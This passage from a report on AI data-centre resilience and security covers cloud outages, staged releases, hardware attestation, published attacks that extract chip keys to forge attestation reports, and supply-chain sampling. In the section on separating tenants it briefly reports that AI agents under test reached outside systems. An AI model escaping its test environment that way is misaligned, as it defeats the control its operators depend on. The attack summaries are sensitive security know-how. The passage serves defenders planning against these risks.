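With 14% of servers missing, each remaining server carries 1.16 times its normal load, which Microsoft had allowed for. With half missing, each carries twice its normal load, and with 80% missing, five times. Each failure therefore made the next more likely. According to Lamanna, quoted in Rediff's *Why Microsoft took so long to recover from massive outage*, the defect spread across the fleet in less than two hours, and at the worst point more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive.

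Two details changed between Microsoft's preliminary account and its final one. Lamanna first attributed the missing 14% to an unrelated problem the day before, but Microsoft's final report (2026) attributed it to planned maintenance. The 80% also seems to apply only to North American servers, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Historic Outlook and Teams Outage*. If so, the failure was most severe in North America and reached the rest of the world when that region's traffic spilled over.

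Microsoft had divided the gateway into thousands of capacity units, and the barriers between units and regions should have contained the damage. According to iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage*, the barriers failed "due to a separate issue", which Lamanna did not describe. This omission is the most important gap in the public account, because smaller units would not have helped if the same issue had let the failure cross between them.

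For the first three hours, engineers also could not tell whether there were too many users or too few servers, because both produce the same reading on a load meter. They did not conclude that servers were missing until 19:20 UTC, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026). Recovery was slow because waiting traffic immediately swamped each restored server. Each machine also had to be taken out of service, restarted, fixed, restarted again and put back into service. The usual tools for undoing a change were little help because this one was months old, so engineers wrote a new update that restored the old code.

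The impact lasted almost 24 hours, according to the dates in 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026). Teams, SharePoint and OneDrive recovered earlier because, unlike Exchange Online, they could move to the other gateway. Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, also failed, although nothing was wrong with its models.

### Finding the hidden dependencies

Designing a service to survive failures like these starts with listing everything it relies on, and most such lists are incomplete. During the AWS outage, some users of Redshift, a data analysis service, could not run queries in any region because a defect made Redshift depend on a permissions lookup in Northern Virginia. That dependency was unlikely to appear on a design diagram. According to AWS re:Post, Amazon's advice site for its customers, the same region hosts the control planes of many global AWS services.

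AWS's customer support website also failed that night. It switched to another region as designed, and there it relied on a program that looks up account details. AWS had prepared for the possibility that this program would stop responding, but it returned invalid answers instead, and the website locked out legitimate customers for almost three hours.

So engineers have to test what happens when each dependency is unavailable, slow or returning wrong data. They can find the dependencies by recording every name lookup and connection a machine makes, especially during startup, and then blocking them one at a time in a test. At an AI serving site, these will probably include address records, account checks, encryption keys, clocks, the store of model weights and the software registry.

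The tools for repairing the system also belong on the list. AWS had to restore some of its internal tools before it could continue the recovery. At Microsoft, responders exchanged more than 11,000 messages in 11 Teams chats while Teams was partly down, according to internal memos described in The Korea Times' *Microsoft declares 'Code Red' after historic outage, internal memos show* (2026). Teams chat worked for most of the outage, but responders should agree beforehand on another way to talk in case their usual one fails.

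### Cells

Engineers can divide the service into cells. A cell is a complete, independent copy of the service that handles a fixed share of the users and shares no data with other cells. AWS's *What is a cell-based architecture?* traces the idea to the watertight compartments in a ship's hull. In an example from AWS's *REL10-BP03 Use bulkhead architectures*, ten cells share the work equally, so if one fails, nine-tenths of requests still go through normally.

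For an AI service, a cell would have several groups of chips, each holding the model, and its own queue, routing software and copy of the account records. A service with ten million users might have 20 cells of half a million users each. When demand grows, the operator adds cells and keeps the existing ones at a size engineers have already tested. AWS's *Why use a cell-based architecture?* says that dividing the work this way is harder than buying a bigger machine, particularly for systems that have to keep data between requests.

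Cells also cost money. Each needs its own spare chips, and one cell's idle chips cannot easily serve another cell's users. Cells cannot be very small, because the largest models need so many chips. All the cells also share the router that assigns users to them, so it should do as little as possible and change rarely.

The rule for what happens when a cell fails matters as much as the separation between cells. If the router moves all the failed cell's users to its neighbours, it can overload them and repeat Microsoft's cascade. If a particular kind of prompt crashes the software that runs the model, and the router retries it in one cell after another, a single user can bring down all 20. Under a safer rule, each cell accepts outside traffic only up to a limit and rejects any request that has already crashed a machine elsewhere.

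Cells do little to protect a training run that keeps every chip in lockstep, because the run is a single failure domain however the operator arranges the building. The operator can still isolate the run from other workloads so that, for example, a serving update at Fairwater cannot also stop a neighboring training job.

### Letting running machines continue

AWS's *Static stability using Availability Zones* defines a system as statically stable if it keeps working when something it depends on fails. Recovery should therefore need as few changes as possible, since changes go through the control plane, which may be what failed.

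AWS's *Zonal services* gives the example of a customer that needs six machines and has three availability zones. If the customer runs two machines in each zone and a zone fails, it must launch two more, probably at the same moment as everyone else in the region. If it runs three in each zone, nine in all, six keep running after any zone fails and it doesn't have to launch more, but it pays for 50% more machines than it needs. This is very expensive for AI chips, so an operator might use the spare machines for work that it can drop within seconds.

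Machines can also stop because their credentials, the digital passes that let them talk to other services, expire. Some Redshift systems in Virginia had survived the database failure but could not renew their credentials. Automation tried to replace them with new machines, which AWS could not launch. The last of the Redshift systems came back at 4:05 a.m. on 21 October, more than a day after the outage began.

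Machines can keep working when the service that issues their credentials is down if those credentials last longer than the longest outage the operator plans for. Security teams prefer short-lived credentials, because one that expires in an hour is of little use to a thief. One compromise is to let a machine keep using an expired credential for work already under way, but not for new work, while the issuing service is unreachable. This gives an attacker a reason to disable that service, so the grace period needs a limit and an alarm.

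### Limiting retries and shedding load

Programs usually retry failed requests. Retrying helps when a packet is dropped, but it adds load to a server that is already overloaded. If a phone app, a gateway and the software that picks a model each make up to three attempts, one question can reach the chips 27 times when they are least able to handle the load. On 13 November 2026, the US Federal Aviation Administration halted flight departures nationwide after old network equipment became unstable. The equipment was receiving about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, according to IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026). The agency steadied the network by blocking two sites that had inconsistent data.

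To keep retries from overloading the system, engineers make each program wait longer after each failure and add a random delay so that thousands of programs don't retry at once. They also set a retry budget. If retries can add no more than 10% to each layer's traffic, three layers together multiply the load by at most about 1.33, instead of the 27 possible when each layer tries three times.

Load shedding means refusing some requests early to finish the others. Suppose a cell can answer 100 questions a second and receives 130. If it accepts them all, the queue grows until every user gives up before the answer arrives, and the chips work on questions nobody is waiting for. If it immediately refuses 30 a second, it can answer the other 100. AWS's leases also needed load shedding, and the company says it will now limit incoming work in the affected systems based on queue length.

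The operator has to decide in advance which requests to refuse when capacity runs short. During its outage, AWS held back background work so that requests with a person waiting could go first. One request to an AI service may need thousands of times as much computing as another, so the operator should estimate the number of tokens rather than count requests, and refuse or shorten the longest jobs first. Automatic protections also need limits. Because the health checks removed so much working capacity, AWS is capping how much a single load balancer may take out of service.

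### Releasing changes in stages

The best-known failure to contain a faulty update came on 19 July 2024. CrowdStrike, a security company, sent a small data file to its software on customers' Windows computers to help it recognise a new kind of attack. The file called for 21 input values but the software supplied only 20, so the software tried to read a value from memory outside the list. Because it ran in the core of Windows, this error crashed the whole machine. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then about 8.5 million computers had crashed, by Microsoft's estimate, and hospitals, banks and airlines had lost service. Many of the machines crashed again on every restart, so technicians had to repair them by hand.

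CrowdStrike released new versions of its software gradually, but it sent data files like this one to everybody at once. A gradual release would have revealed the problem early, since the crash was immediate and obvious. If the company had first sent the file to 1% of customers and waited 15 minutes, the file would have crashed perhaps 85,000 computers.

A staged release has to cover everything that can change how the system behaves, including settings, address records, access rules, data files and, for an AI service, new model weights. In October 2025, for example, a faulty configuration change in Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, disrupted Microsoft 365 for more than eight hours, according to Microsoft's *MO1181369* (2025).

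Cells make the stages of a rollout easy to define. A change goes to a test cell, then to one small live cell, then to a few more, with a pause after each. Software compares the changed cells with the unchanged ones on error rates, speed, memory use and, for a model, the answers to a fixed set of questions. If the two groups differ by more than a set amount, the software automatically restores the old version. Each machine must already have the old version stored on it, because it can't download a copy if the new version has broken the network.

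A pause of a few hours or weeks between stages reveals only the faults that appear under the conditions during that pause, which is how the July defect at Microsoft got through. The early stages therefore need the newest hardware as well as the oldest, and real traffic at its daily peak. Engineers can also choose a day to push a live cell well past its normal load. Lamanna told colleagues that the component at fault in July had been through roughly ten years of failures that Microsoft considered acceptable. Recovering from many small failures is weak evidence that a system can recover from a large one, because in a small failure there are always healthy servers to take the traffic.

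### Patching fast or releasing slowly

When a change fixes a security flaw, every pause between stages leaves some machines open to attack. AI has turned this from an occasional problem into a constant one by finding flaws much faster than people did. *The Invisible Backbone*, a 2026 paper from the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, cites Anthropic's statement that its Mythos model found thousands of serious vulnerabilities. A year earlier, AI models had been finding them in single or double digits. Anthropic's contractors still had to check each report, and the software's owners then have to fix the real flaws before attackers find them with similar tools.

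Hurried fixes can cause outages. On 17 November 2026 the classified network of the US National Security Agency (NSA) degraded during what the agency called routine maintenance. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, blamed patches for a flaw in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. Researchers had used AI to find the flaw in October, and it could let hackers take over servers remotely. The Straits Times' *As string of tech outages raises alarm, Trump says everything is 'fine'* (2026) also cites a newspaper report that such fixes had temporarily overwhelmed systems, but Reuters could not verify the report. Clayton's account is stronger evidence, though he gave it on the day of the outage.

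Microsoft, by contrast, worries that urgent fixes spread too slowly. Jason Henderson, who runs the core of Microsoft 365, told staff that one such fix had taken five to six days to reach every server. He wants fixes for the most urgent security problems to be deployed safely worldwide within an hour of detection, but admitted that Microsoft cannot yet do this.

A rough calculation shows why he wants this. Suppose an open flaw gives attackers a 1% chance per day of getting in. Six days of exposure then carry a risk of nearly 6%, against 0.04% for one hour. If one urgent patch in 200 crashes the machines it reaches, sending each patch everywhere at once carries a 0.5% chance of a total outage. Both figures are invented, but at similar rates, taking six days to patch would be too slow and patching without stages would be reckless.

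An hour is long enough for a staged release if the stages are short. Four stages of 15 minutes would have stopped the CrowdStrike file at the first stage. They would have missed Microsoft's July defect, but a release staged over several weeks missed it too. Most of the benefit of a slow release comes from its first few minutes on a few machines, so an operator should never skip them, however urgent the fix. The remaining risk is a fault that takes hours to appear, such as a slow memory leak. For that, the operator needs a quick way to restore the old version and a few cells that still run it behind extra protection.

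Engineers can often make a patch less urgent by blocking the dangerous kind of request, or turning off the flawed feature, before the patch is ready. They can patch the machines that face the internet first and leave for later those that only a few trusted programs can reach. It also helps to send ordinary changes down the fast route every week, so that the route has been used before an emergency.

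Installing a patch usually means taking machines out of service in groups, as Microsoft was doing on 12 November, so frequent patching reduces the capacity an operator can rely on. If a round of patching takes two days and happens once a month, the fleet is short of capacity 7% of the time. With ten rounds a month, the figure is 67%, and most traffic surges will arrive while machines are out of service. An operator patching that often should base its load limits on the capacity of the reduced fleet.

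### One strong system or several different ones

Even in a divided system, one flaw can reach every cell if they all run the same software on the same chips. People in security have long argued about whether to go further and run different systems side by side, and the outages of late 2026 revived the argument. Kehoe (2026), in *Microsoft Outage Exposes Concentration Risks in Digital Infrastructure*, noted that more than 450 million paid business seats rely on Microsoft 365, so a single fault can stop work for all of them. CityNews' *The Outage Flu of 2026* (2026) borrowed the term monoculture from farming and warned that an attacker could do far more damage than these accidents did. The best evidence for diversity comes from the Microsoft outage, in which the services that could use both of Microsoft's two differently designed gateway systems recovered first.

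The main argument for running one system is that staff can give it their full attention. Two systems have two sets of flaws to find and patch, and twice the code to understand. Experienced people are scarce, and Liz Fong-Jones, a specialist in keeping software running, told Reuters that part of a system's resilience comes from people who know it well. Two systems are also often less independent than they look. After the AWS outage, InfoQ reported that customers discussed spreading their work across regions or leaving the public cloud. But a company that pays for two clouds and signs its administrators in through one of them still has a single point of failure. Even truly independent systems can cause new failures. The switch between Microsoft's two gateways put the extra traffic on the faulty one.

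The answer also depends on what the operator is trying to prevent. Suppose each system independently has a 10% chance of a serious flaw in a given year. If both systems hold the weights, a thief needs a flaw in only one of them, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.9², or 19%. A total outage requires flaws in both, and the chance of that is 0.1², or 1%. Using two systems instead of one therefore nearly doubles the risk of theft but cuts the risk of a total outage by 90%.

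A training campus with a secret model should therefore lean towards one system that its staff know thoroughly, while a public service should lean towards several. Few companies can afford two of everything, since a second make of AI chip means writing and testing much of the software twice. All the cells stop without the address records, the account check and administrators' emergency access, so the money is probably best spent on a second, differently built version of each, which costs little compared with the chips.

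## Checking hardware, firmware and software before trusting them

A second version of the account check works as a backup only if an attacker has not already tampered with both versions. Servers from competing makers can contain the same firmware or open-source package, and anyone who alters it has a way into all of them. Operators therefore want evidence about each machine before they give it work. Modern chips can provide some of this evidence through cryptography, and the rest comes from controlling how software enters the system and inspecting a sample of the hardware.

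### How a machine shows what it is running

Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) starts from a device with a unique pair of keys built into it and a certificate from the vendor that vouches for them. The private key stays inside the chip and signs messages, and anyone can use the public key to check the signatures. Engineers call this part of the chip the root of trust, because every later check depends on it. A typical start-up then goes like this:

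1. When the power comes on, the chip runs a short program fixed in its silicon, which nobody can change after manufacture.
2. That program loads the next piece of firmware, checks the maker's signature on it, and stops if the signature is wrong.
3. It also takes a measurement of the firmware. This is a hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if a single bit of the code changes. Each stage measures the next one before handing over control.
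4. A separate computer, the verifier, sends the machine a random number. The chip returns a report containing the measurements and that number, signed with its private key.
5. The verifier checks the signature, the certificate behind it, and the measurements against a list of approved versions. If everything matches, it admits the machine, often by sending a key that decrypts the model's weights. A machine that fails gets no key and no work.

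The last two steps are attestation. The random number prevents an intruder from replaying a report that the machine produced when it was still clean. To avoid storing every measurement separately, a chip can fold each one into a running value:

new value = hash(old value, hash of the next piece of code)

Nobody can run a hash backwards, so malicious code that loads late in the process cannot remove the record of its own arrival.

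Signatures alone leave a gap, because an old version of the firmware still carries a valid signature after somebody finds a flaw in it. An attacker could reinstall the old version and use the flaw. AMD's server processors close this gap by giving each firmware version its own signing key. As Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, describe it, the chip hashes a root secret repeatedly, and newer versions get fewer hashes:

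secret for version v = root secret hashed (255 − v) times

Version 11 therefore receives the root secret hashed 244 times, and version 10 receives it hashed 245 times. Version 11 can compute version 10's secret by hashing its own once more, but version 10 cannot reverse the hash to get version 11's, so old firmware cannot pass as new.

The scheme fails if the root secret gets out, and Shen and Qin extracted that secret from Milan, the first generation of AMD processors to use the scheme. Their attack needed only software and the control over the host that a cloud operator or successful intruder would have. AMD acknowledged the flaw that gave them initial access and issued a security brief on it. An attacker with the secret can forge a valid report for any firmware version, so operators who still have Milan servers can't solve the problem by requiring the newest one. The cautious course is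 to keep the most valuable models off those machines.

### What attestation leaves out

*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to AMD's protection for virtual machines, explains that the main limit of attestation is that it shows what code a machine loaded but not whether the code is right. The Microsoft servers that failed on 12 November would have passed attestation, because the defective software was exactly what Microsoft meant to run.

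An attestation report describes the code as it was when it loaded, so the start-up measurements stay the same if an intruder later exploits a flaw in the running program. MITRE's *Continuous Remote Attestation Framework* (2026), a draft from a non-profit that does research for the US government, covers repeated checks and how often to make them. Repeating the check limits how long a machine can run on an outdated approval, but it finds only changes that the chip measures again.

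An attestation report also doesn't show where the machine is or who has it. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, gives the example of Google, which publishes the firmware for its cloud's protected virtual machines. Anyone could run that firmware on a suitable server in a basement, and the resulting report would look the same as one from a Google data centre.

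The attestation report also has to reach the verifier safely. *Intra-handshake.fail* (Sardar, 2026) describes a flaw in protocols that send attestation evidence during the opening exchange of an encrypted connection. Attackers can exploit it without physical access, and it scored 7.5 out of 10 for severity, higher than any hardware attack Sardar lists beside it. Sardar concludes that sending evidence this way should not become a standard.

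The verifier is a shared dependency, like those that took down AWS and Microsoft. If it stops, running machines can continue, but restarted machines cannot rejoin the fleet. A missing entry in the list of approved versions would have the same effect, and operators would probably discover it during a mass restart, when they most need machines back. Operators should release changes to that list in stages, keep local copies of the chip makers' certificates, and run a verifier in each cell.

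### Confidential computing on AI chips

Companies that rent their computing, as OpenAI and Anthropic mostly do, have reason to want protection from the data center's owner. Ordinary encryption protects data in storage and on the network, but a chip has to decrypt data to calculate with it. Confidential computing protects data during the calculation, using encryption keys that the host's software never holds.

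*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes confidential computing on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The customer's program runs in a protected virtual machine on the server's CPU, and the GPU starts in a confidential mode. Hardware encrypts the links between the CPU and GPU and between GPUs. The customer checks signed reports from the CPU and the GPU, and the GPU releases its session keys only after those checks succeed. Weights, prompts and answers then stay protected throughout.

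The previous generation, the H100, protected less. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that its memory and the direct links between GPUs were unprotected, so a job spread over several GPUs had to send its traffic through the host. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) reports that protection on that generation slowed work that moved a lot of data between the CPU and GPU, while work consisting mostly of arithmetic ran at nearly full speed.

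Blackwell still leaves the host with some power. *The Serialized Bridge* explains that on servers with eight linked GPUs, the host runs the software that controls the switches between them. From inside the virtual machine, a customer can verify the GPU's mode and see whether the links look healthy, but has to rely on the host to run the switches properly. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) points out that whoever controls the host can also shut the job down at any time. Confidential computing therefore defends a training run against theft and some kinds of tampering, but not against someone who only wants to stop it.

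### Cheap physical attacks and forged reports

Two groups of researchers showed in 2025 that a person who can open the server can defeat the protection on the main processor. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that both groups exploited the way current server processors encrypt memory, in which the same data at the same address always produces the same scrambled result. An attacker who places a device between the memory and the rest of the machine can use this repetition to work out secrets without breaking the encryption.

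In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) attacked recent Intel and AMD servers with second-hand equipment costing less than $1,000. An earlier estimate for such a set-up was about $170,000. They extracted the key that signs reports from an Intel machine whose status was fully up to date, which let them sign any report they liked. They also presented an Nvidia report from a different computer as their own, and ran unprotected GPU work while passing Nvidia's check.

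Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeated that its technology does not promise to stop physical attacks of this type. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gave the same reason for planning no fix. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that it cannot repair the memory encryption with an update, so the weakness will last as long as the processors do. For another physical attack, where an update could help, AMD issued mitigations even though its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) again put the attack outside the company's threat model.

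It's hard to fault the vendors, since they never promised protection from whoever holds the hardware. But in most clouds, as *AMD SEV-SNP* notes, the company that runs the host software also holds the hardware. The customer is supposed to distrust that company's software while trusting the company completely with the hardware.

Software attacks have also broken these protections, which weakens the argument that restricting physical access is enough. *Staleus* (2026) showed that malicious host software could read and write inside an AMD virtual machine that had passed attestation.

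How much physical attacks matter to a large AI operator depends on which chips its verifier accepts. Guards and cameras make it difficult to fit a device to a running server unnoticed, although the Ritual essay estimates that this takes about 15 minutes, which is short enough to worry about insiders. But if the verifier accepts any genuine chip, an attacker does not have to enter the building. They can buy a server, extract its key at home, and use the key to forge reports for a machine they control. The defence is to accept only processors and GPUs that staff have registered in the operator's own halls. Chuang and colleagues suggest a list like this, and Intel has designed a way for an operator to sign a statement that it possesses a particular processor, though the tools had not shipped when the Ritual essay appeared.

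If someone extracted a server's key while it sat in a warehouse, the server would still look genuine on arrival and be registered. In Intel's design, a factory reset gives the processor a new identifier, so reports forged under the old one no longer match. Staff should do this reset after delivery and before registration.

### What the SL5 draft asks of chips

The SL5 draft calls for AI chips that protect a model even when an attacker controls the server around them. Thiergart and colleagues list the features below, and Blackwell has only some of them.

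| Required feature | Why it matters | Nvidia Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and keys fixed in hardware, with attestation | Other machines can check the chip before sending it data | Present |
| Encrypted links between chips | A tap on a cable reveals nothing useful | Present |
| Memory that the chip itself closes to the host | An intruder on the server cannot read the weights | Depends on the server's processor |
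| Refusal to run any unsigned code | An intruder cannot start a program that copies the weights | Depends on the server's processor |
| Tamper protection for the computing cores and memory | Data is unencrypted there during the calculation | Outside the vendor's threat model |

The *TEE.fail* result makes dependence on the server's processor the most serious gap, because breaking the processor's protection can also undermine the GPU's. Thiergart and colleagues point to Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design in which the AI chip controls its own memory and does not rely on the processor.

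No current product solves another problem in the draft, called composition. A chip might check that each operation it runs is signed and harmless, but a hostile host could still arrange harmless operations in an order that leaks the weights. The chip could refuse any unapproved sequence. Alternatively, engineers could fuse many small operations into a few large programs and verify that those do not leak the weights, alone or together. The second approach does not need the chip maker's help, but it complicates the software.

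Buyers have to ask for the missing features before the maker sends a design to the factory, and the draft leaves open whether suitable chips will be ready by its target date. Until those chips exist, operators have to rely on guarded rooms and vetted staff instead.

### The small computer that controls the server

Most servers contain a second computer, the baseboard management controller, with its own processor, firmware and network connection. Technicians use it to restart the server, reinstall its software or read its temperature remotely, even when the main processor is off. According to Censys' *CISA Warning Issued for AMI MegaRAC SPx*, the controller's firmware is outside the operating system's control and has full access to the machine. Security software on the server can therefore do little about an intruder in the controller.

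In March 2025 the security company Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in MegaRAC, AMI's controller software, that let an attacker log in remotely without a password. The flaw received the maximum severity score of 10. SecurityWeek's *CISA Warns AMI BMC Vulnerability Exploited in the Wild* reports that an attacker could take control of the server, install malware, alter the firmware and damage the motherboard. AMI released patches the same month.

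On 25 June, CISA (2025), the US government's cybersecurity agency, added the flaw to its list of flaws that attackers are known to be using. It was the first management controller flaw on the list, according to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*. Federal agencies had until mid-July to patch, or to stop using products that had no remedy. Attackers were therefore using the flaw within about three and a half months of its disclosure, when some servers evidently still lacked the patch.

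The flaw affected servers from HPE, Lenovo, Asus and ASRock. A company that bought from two of these makers to avoid depending on one would have had the same flaw in both sets of servers. Purchase orders would not show this common-cause failure, but a company can find it by asking each server maker who wrote the controller's firmware.

The controller also matters for attestation, because it can often rewrite the firmware that the main processor loads at start-up. Shen and Qin used it to do this on their own test server. A separate root of trust that measures the firmware before it runs would catch unapproved code. Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture* describes an industry baseline that requires servers to have such a root of trust, signatures that should resist future quantum computers, and protection against old firmware versions. Operators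 also need to treat a compromised machine's firmware as suspect even after a clean reinstall of the operating system.

### Software from other people

A training program uses many open-source packages, which in turn use others. An attacker who steals one maintainer's login can publish a malicious version under that person's name, and every system set to fetch the latest version will install it. The cloud takeover that CyberScoop described began with one stolen developer token, and similar tokens control many software packages. On an AI machine, a malicious package could copy weights, alter gradients or look for a way out of its container, the software boundary around one tenant's programs.

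The simplest defence is pinning. Engineers record the exact version and hash of every package, and the installer rejects anything else. A new malicious release then has no effect until somebody chooses to adopt it. Pinning also delays security fixes, so an operator who wants to patch within an hour needs a fast way to approve one new version without unpinning everything.

The new version should wait in a staging area before adoption. The SL5 draft requires all outside data, including code and possibly poisoned training data, to be kept physically separate from internal systems until automated screening clears it. People then review whatever the screening flags. The screening is still unreliable against a sophisticated attacker, who may write code to mislead the AI systems that review it, as Thiergart and colleagues note. Waiting several days adds some protection because other users may discover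 the problem first, but this works less well as more companies wait.

Once approved code is signed, machines can block everything else. Inside the enclaves that hold the most sensitive weights, the draft allows only tested and signed programs and bans interactive coding. These rules would badly slow research if they applied everywhere, so experiments, including those written by AI models, can run in confined environments outside the enclaves.

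A signature shows who approved a program, but not whether the program matches the source code that people reviewed, because an intruder on the build server could add something before the program is signed. With reproducible builds, the same source always produces exactly the same file, so two teams can build it on separate machines and compare hashes. An attacker would then have to compromise both machines in the same way to avoid detection. According to the Ritual essay, Google's virtual-machine firmware can't be checked this way. Google signs the measurements of the finished file but doesn't publish the source, so outsiders have to reverse-engineer the file to learn what it does.

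An inventory speeds up the response to a bad package or a flaw like AMI's, though it prevents neither by itself. When staff learn of the problem, they can look up which machines are affected instead of searching every machine. Participants in a NIST project on chip security want such records and cryptographic identities to follow hardware throughout its life. The SL5 draft calls for a list of direct suppliers ranked by importance, and for checks that reach fourth- and fifth-level suppliers. For the few components whose risk remains unacceptable, it suggests custom development, with the company keeping the source code, build scripts and tests.

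### How many chips to inspect

A chip altered in the factory would still have a genuine key and a valid certificate, so checking them would not reveal the change. Thiergart and colleagues warn that a backdoor installed at that stage could bypass every other security mechanism. The remaining option is to inspect the hardware, using methods such as X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests. The operator cannot do this for every chip in a large delivery, so it has to decide how many to inspect.

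Suppose that a share p of the chips are bad, and that inspectors draw n chips at random from a large delivery and never miss a bad one. The formula for repeated attacks then gives

chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of the chips are bad, a buyer needs to test 299 randomly chosen chips to have a 95% chance of finding a bad one, because 299 is the smallest n for which 0.99ⁿ is at most 0.05. The number hardly depends on the size of the delivery, so it is about the same for 100,000 chips as for a million.

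A careful attacker would alter fewer than 1% of the chips. If a buyer inspects n chips at random from a delivery of N, and K of the N are altered, the chance of missing every altered chip is roughly (1 − n/N)^K. With 10 altered chips in 100,000, the buyer would have to inspect about 26,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

| Tampered chips in 100,000 | Chips to inspect for a 95% chance of finding one |
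|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 300 |
| 100 | about 2,950 |
| 10 | about 26,000 |
| 1 | 95,000 |

If each inspection took two hours (an illustrative figure), one person would need about 15 weeks to inspect 299 chips and about 26 years to inspect 26,000. If ten chips were bad, inspecting 299 would give only a 3% chance of finding any of them.

Real inspections also miss some tampered chips. If a test catches a tampered chip half the time, the sample has to double, to about 600 in the first case and 52,000 in the second. If the test catches only one in five, inspecting all 100,000 chips would still leave an 11% chance of missing all ten.

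Sampling is therefore good at finding problems that affect a whole batch, such as counterfeits or a security feature that doesn't work. The SL5 draft, for example, has the company test a sample of AI chips before accepting a delivery, to confirm that the host cannot read their protected memory, that their attestation reports are valid, and that they reject unsigned firmware. A design flaw in any of these features would show up in the first few chips tested.

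Inspecting a sample of chips is very unlikely to catch a handful of altered ones, so the operator needs other defenses. Attestation takes little effort per machine, so the operator can run it on every chip and catch altered firmware, though not altered silicon. Buyers can also avoid telling suppliers which chips will go to the most sensitive site, and then choose those chips at random. An attacker who wants a good chance of reaching that site then has to tamper with many more chips, which makes sampling more likely to find one. Inspectors have to pick their own samples, because a supplier who chooses them can send only good chips.

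### Parts made in rival states

When a part comes from a rival state, someone there may alter it or the government may stop its sale. IAPS raises both risks about the Chinese components in Western AI data centres, and wants governments to map these dependencies before trying to remove them. Operators can map their own dependencies by adding the country of origin to their list of components that could stop the site.

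The usual remedies tend to address only one of the two risks, backdoors and sales bans. Stockpiling spare parts protects a site against a ban, but spares from the same factory as the originals may contain the same backdoor. Careful inspection may find a backdoor but does not protect against a ban. A second supplier in another country helps with both, as long as it does not buy its key parts from the first, which is why the draft's checks on lower-level suppliers matter.

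Moving every purchase out of China would take years, so it makes sense to start with parts that contain software and a network connection, such as pump or power controllers, because an attacker could send them commands. Parts with the longest delivery times can come next. Where a risky controller has to stay, engineers can remove its remote access or put it on an isolated network.

Country of origin is also an imperfect guide. IAPS notes that products made elsewhere may be open to tampering too. A server assembled in a friendly country can contain firmware from anywhere, and an intelligence service can bribe a technician there too. A Chinese company that trains its models on American chips has the same problem in reverse, and inspecting a sample of them is no more likely to reveal tampering.

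## Separating tenants, management networks and sites

Some altered machines will pass every check, so the operator also has to limit what each machine can reach. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that AI agents it was testing reached outside systems in July 2026, so the operator has to treat the workloads themselves as possible intruders.

### Why the back-end network is hard to defend

Ordinary network traffic passes through the receiving computer's operating system, which can refuse it. Back-end networks bypass that check with remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which a network card reads or writes another machine's memory without involving that machine's processor. Bångsbo, Hersi and colleagues (2026), in *Securing High-Performance Data Transfers*, measured a delay of 0.74 microseconds with RDMA and 8.95 with an ordinary connection. Training jobs exchange gradients at every step, so engineers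 won't readily give up that speed.

A machine that accepts RDMA traffic issues a key for each region of memory it shares. *An RDMA-First Object Storage System with SmartNIC Offload* (2025) explains that anyone with a valid key and the memory address can then read or write there without further checks. If a key leaks or covers too much memory, one tenant can copy or corrupt another's data, and security software on the victim's machine may not detect it. Keys that expire quickly and cover only a small region reduce the damage.

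The usual tools for separating tenants also don't control this traffic. Kubernetes, the most common software for running containers across many machines, has network policies that control which containers may talk to each other. According to *Multi-tenant Kubernetes Use Cases for AI, Secure Computing and Data Services* (2026), those policies cover ordinary internet-style traffic but have no effect on RDMA. An auditor who read only the policies could conclude that two tenants were separate even though their containers shared a back-end network card.

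RDMA has no built-in encryption, and adding it on hardware without encryption circuits is slow. Bångsbo and colleagues programmed a network switch to encrypt RDMA traffic, and throughput peaked at 1.9 gigabits per second, compared with 37.2 for unencrypted transfers. The switch had no encryption circuits and needed ten passes for every 16 bytes, so a 128-byte packet went through it 80 times. Dedicated circuits are much faster but still add overhead. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* found that the overhead of encrypting the links between these GPUs grows with the traffic on them, so training jobs whose GPUs communicate heavily slow down the most.

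### Oracle's design

Oracle, which rents out large GPU clusters, divides its system into three networks. The front-end network connects servers to storage, other cloud services and the internet. The back-end network connects the servers working on one job, and a third network connects the chips inside a server or a small group of servers. The management network is separate from all three, and tenants should have no route to it.

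Oracle's customers get whole servers with full administrator rights, so Oracle cannot rely on any software running on those servers to keep tenants apart. On its Ethernet clusters, a server cannot use the back-end network until it has proved its identity, and the switch then places it in the right customer's cluster. InfiniBand, a network technology common in supercomputers, has no such admission step. Its central controller, the subnet manager, runs on the same network it controls and has to communicate with every customer's network card. InfiniBand's designers assumed that users would not attack each other, so Oracle added several protections:

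- **Partitions.** Each cluster gets its own partition, and every packet carries a 16-bit partition key. Every card also has to belong to a default partition so that it can reach the subnet manager. Oracle makes customers' cards "limited" members there, which lets them talk to the manager but not to one another.
- **Two enforcement points.** The card's firmware checks the partition key, and customers cannot replace that firmware because the card accepts only signed versions. The switch next to the card checks the key again, drops packets that do not match and reports them.
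- **A fixed map.** The subnet manager assigns cards to partitions by a hardware identifier, which a customer with administrator rights can change to match someone else's. Oracle therefore records the identifiers at the factory and gives the manager a map of which card belongs at which switch port. If an identifier turns up in the wrong place, the manager disables only that port. Without the map it might disable both cards, and an attacker could knock a neighbour offline just by copying its identifier.
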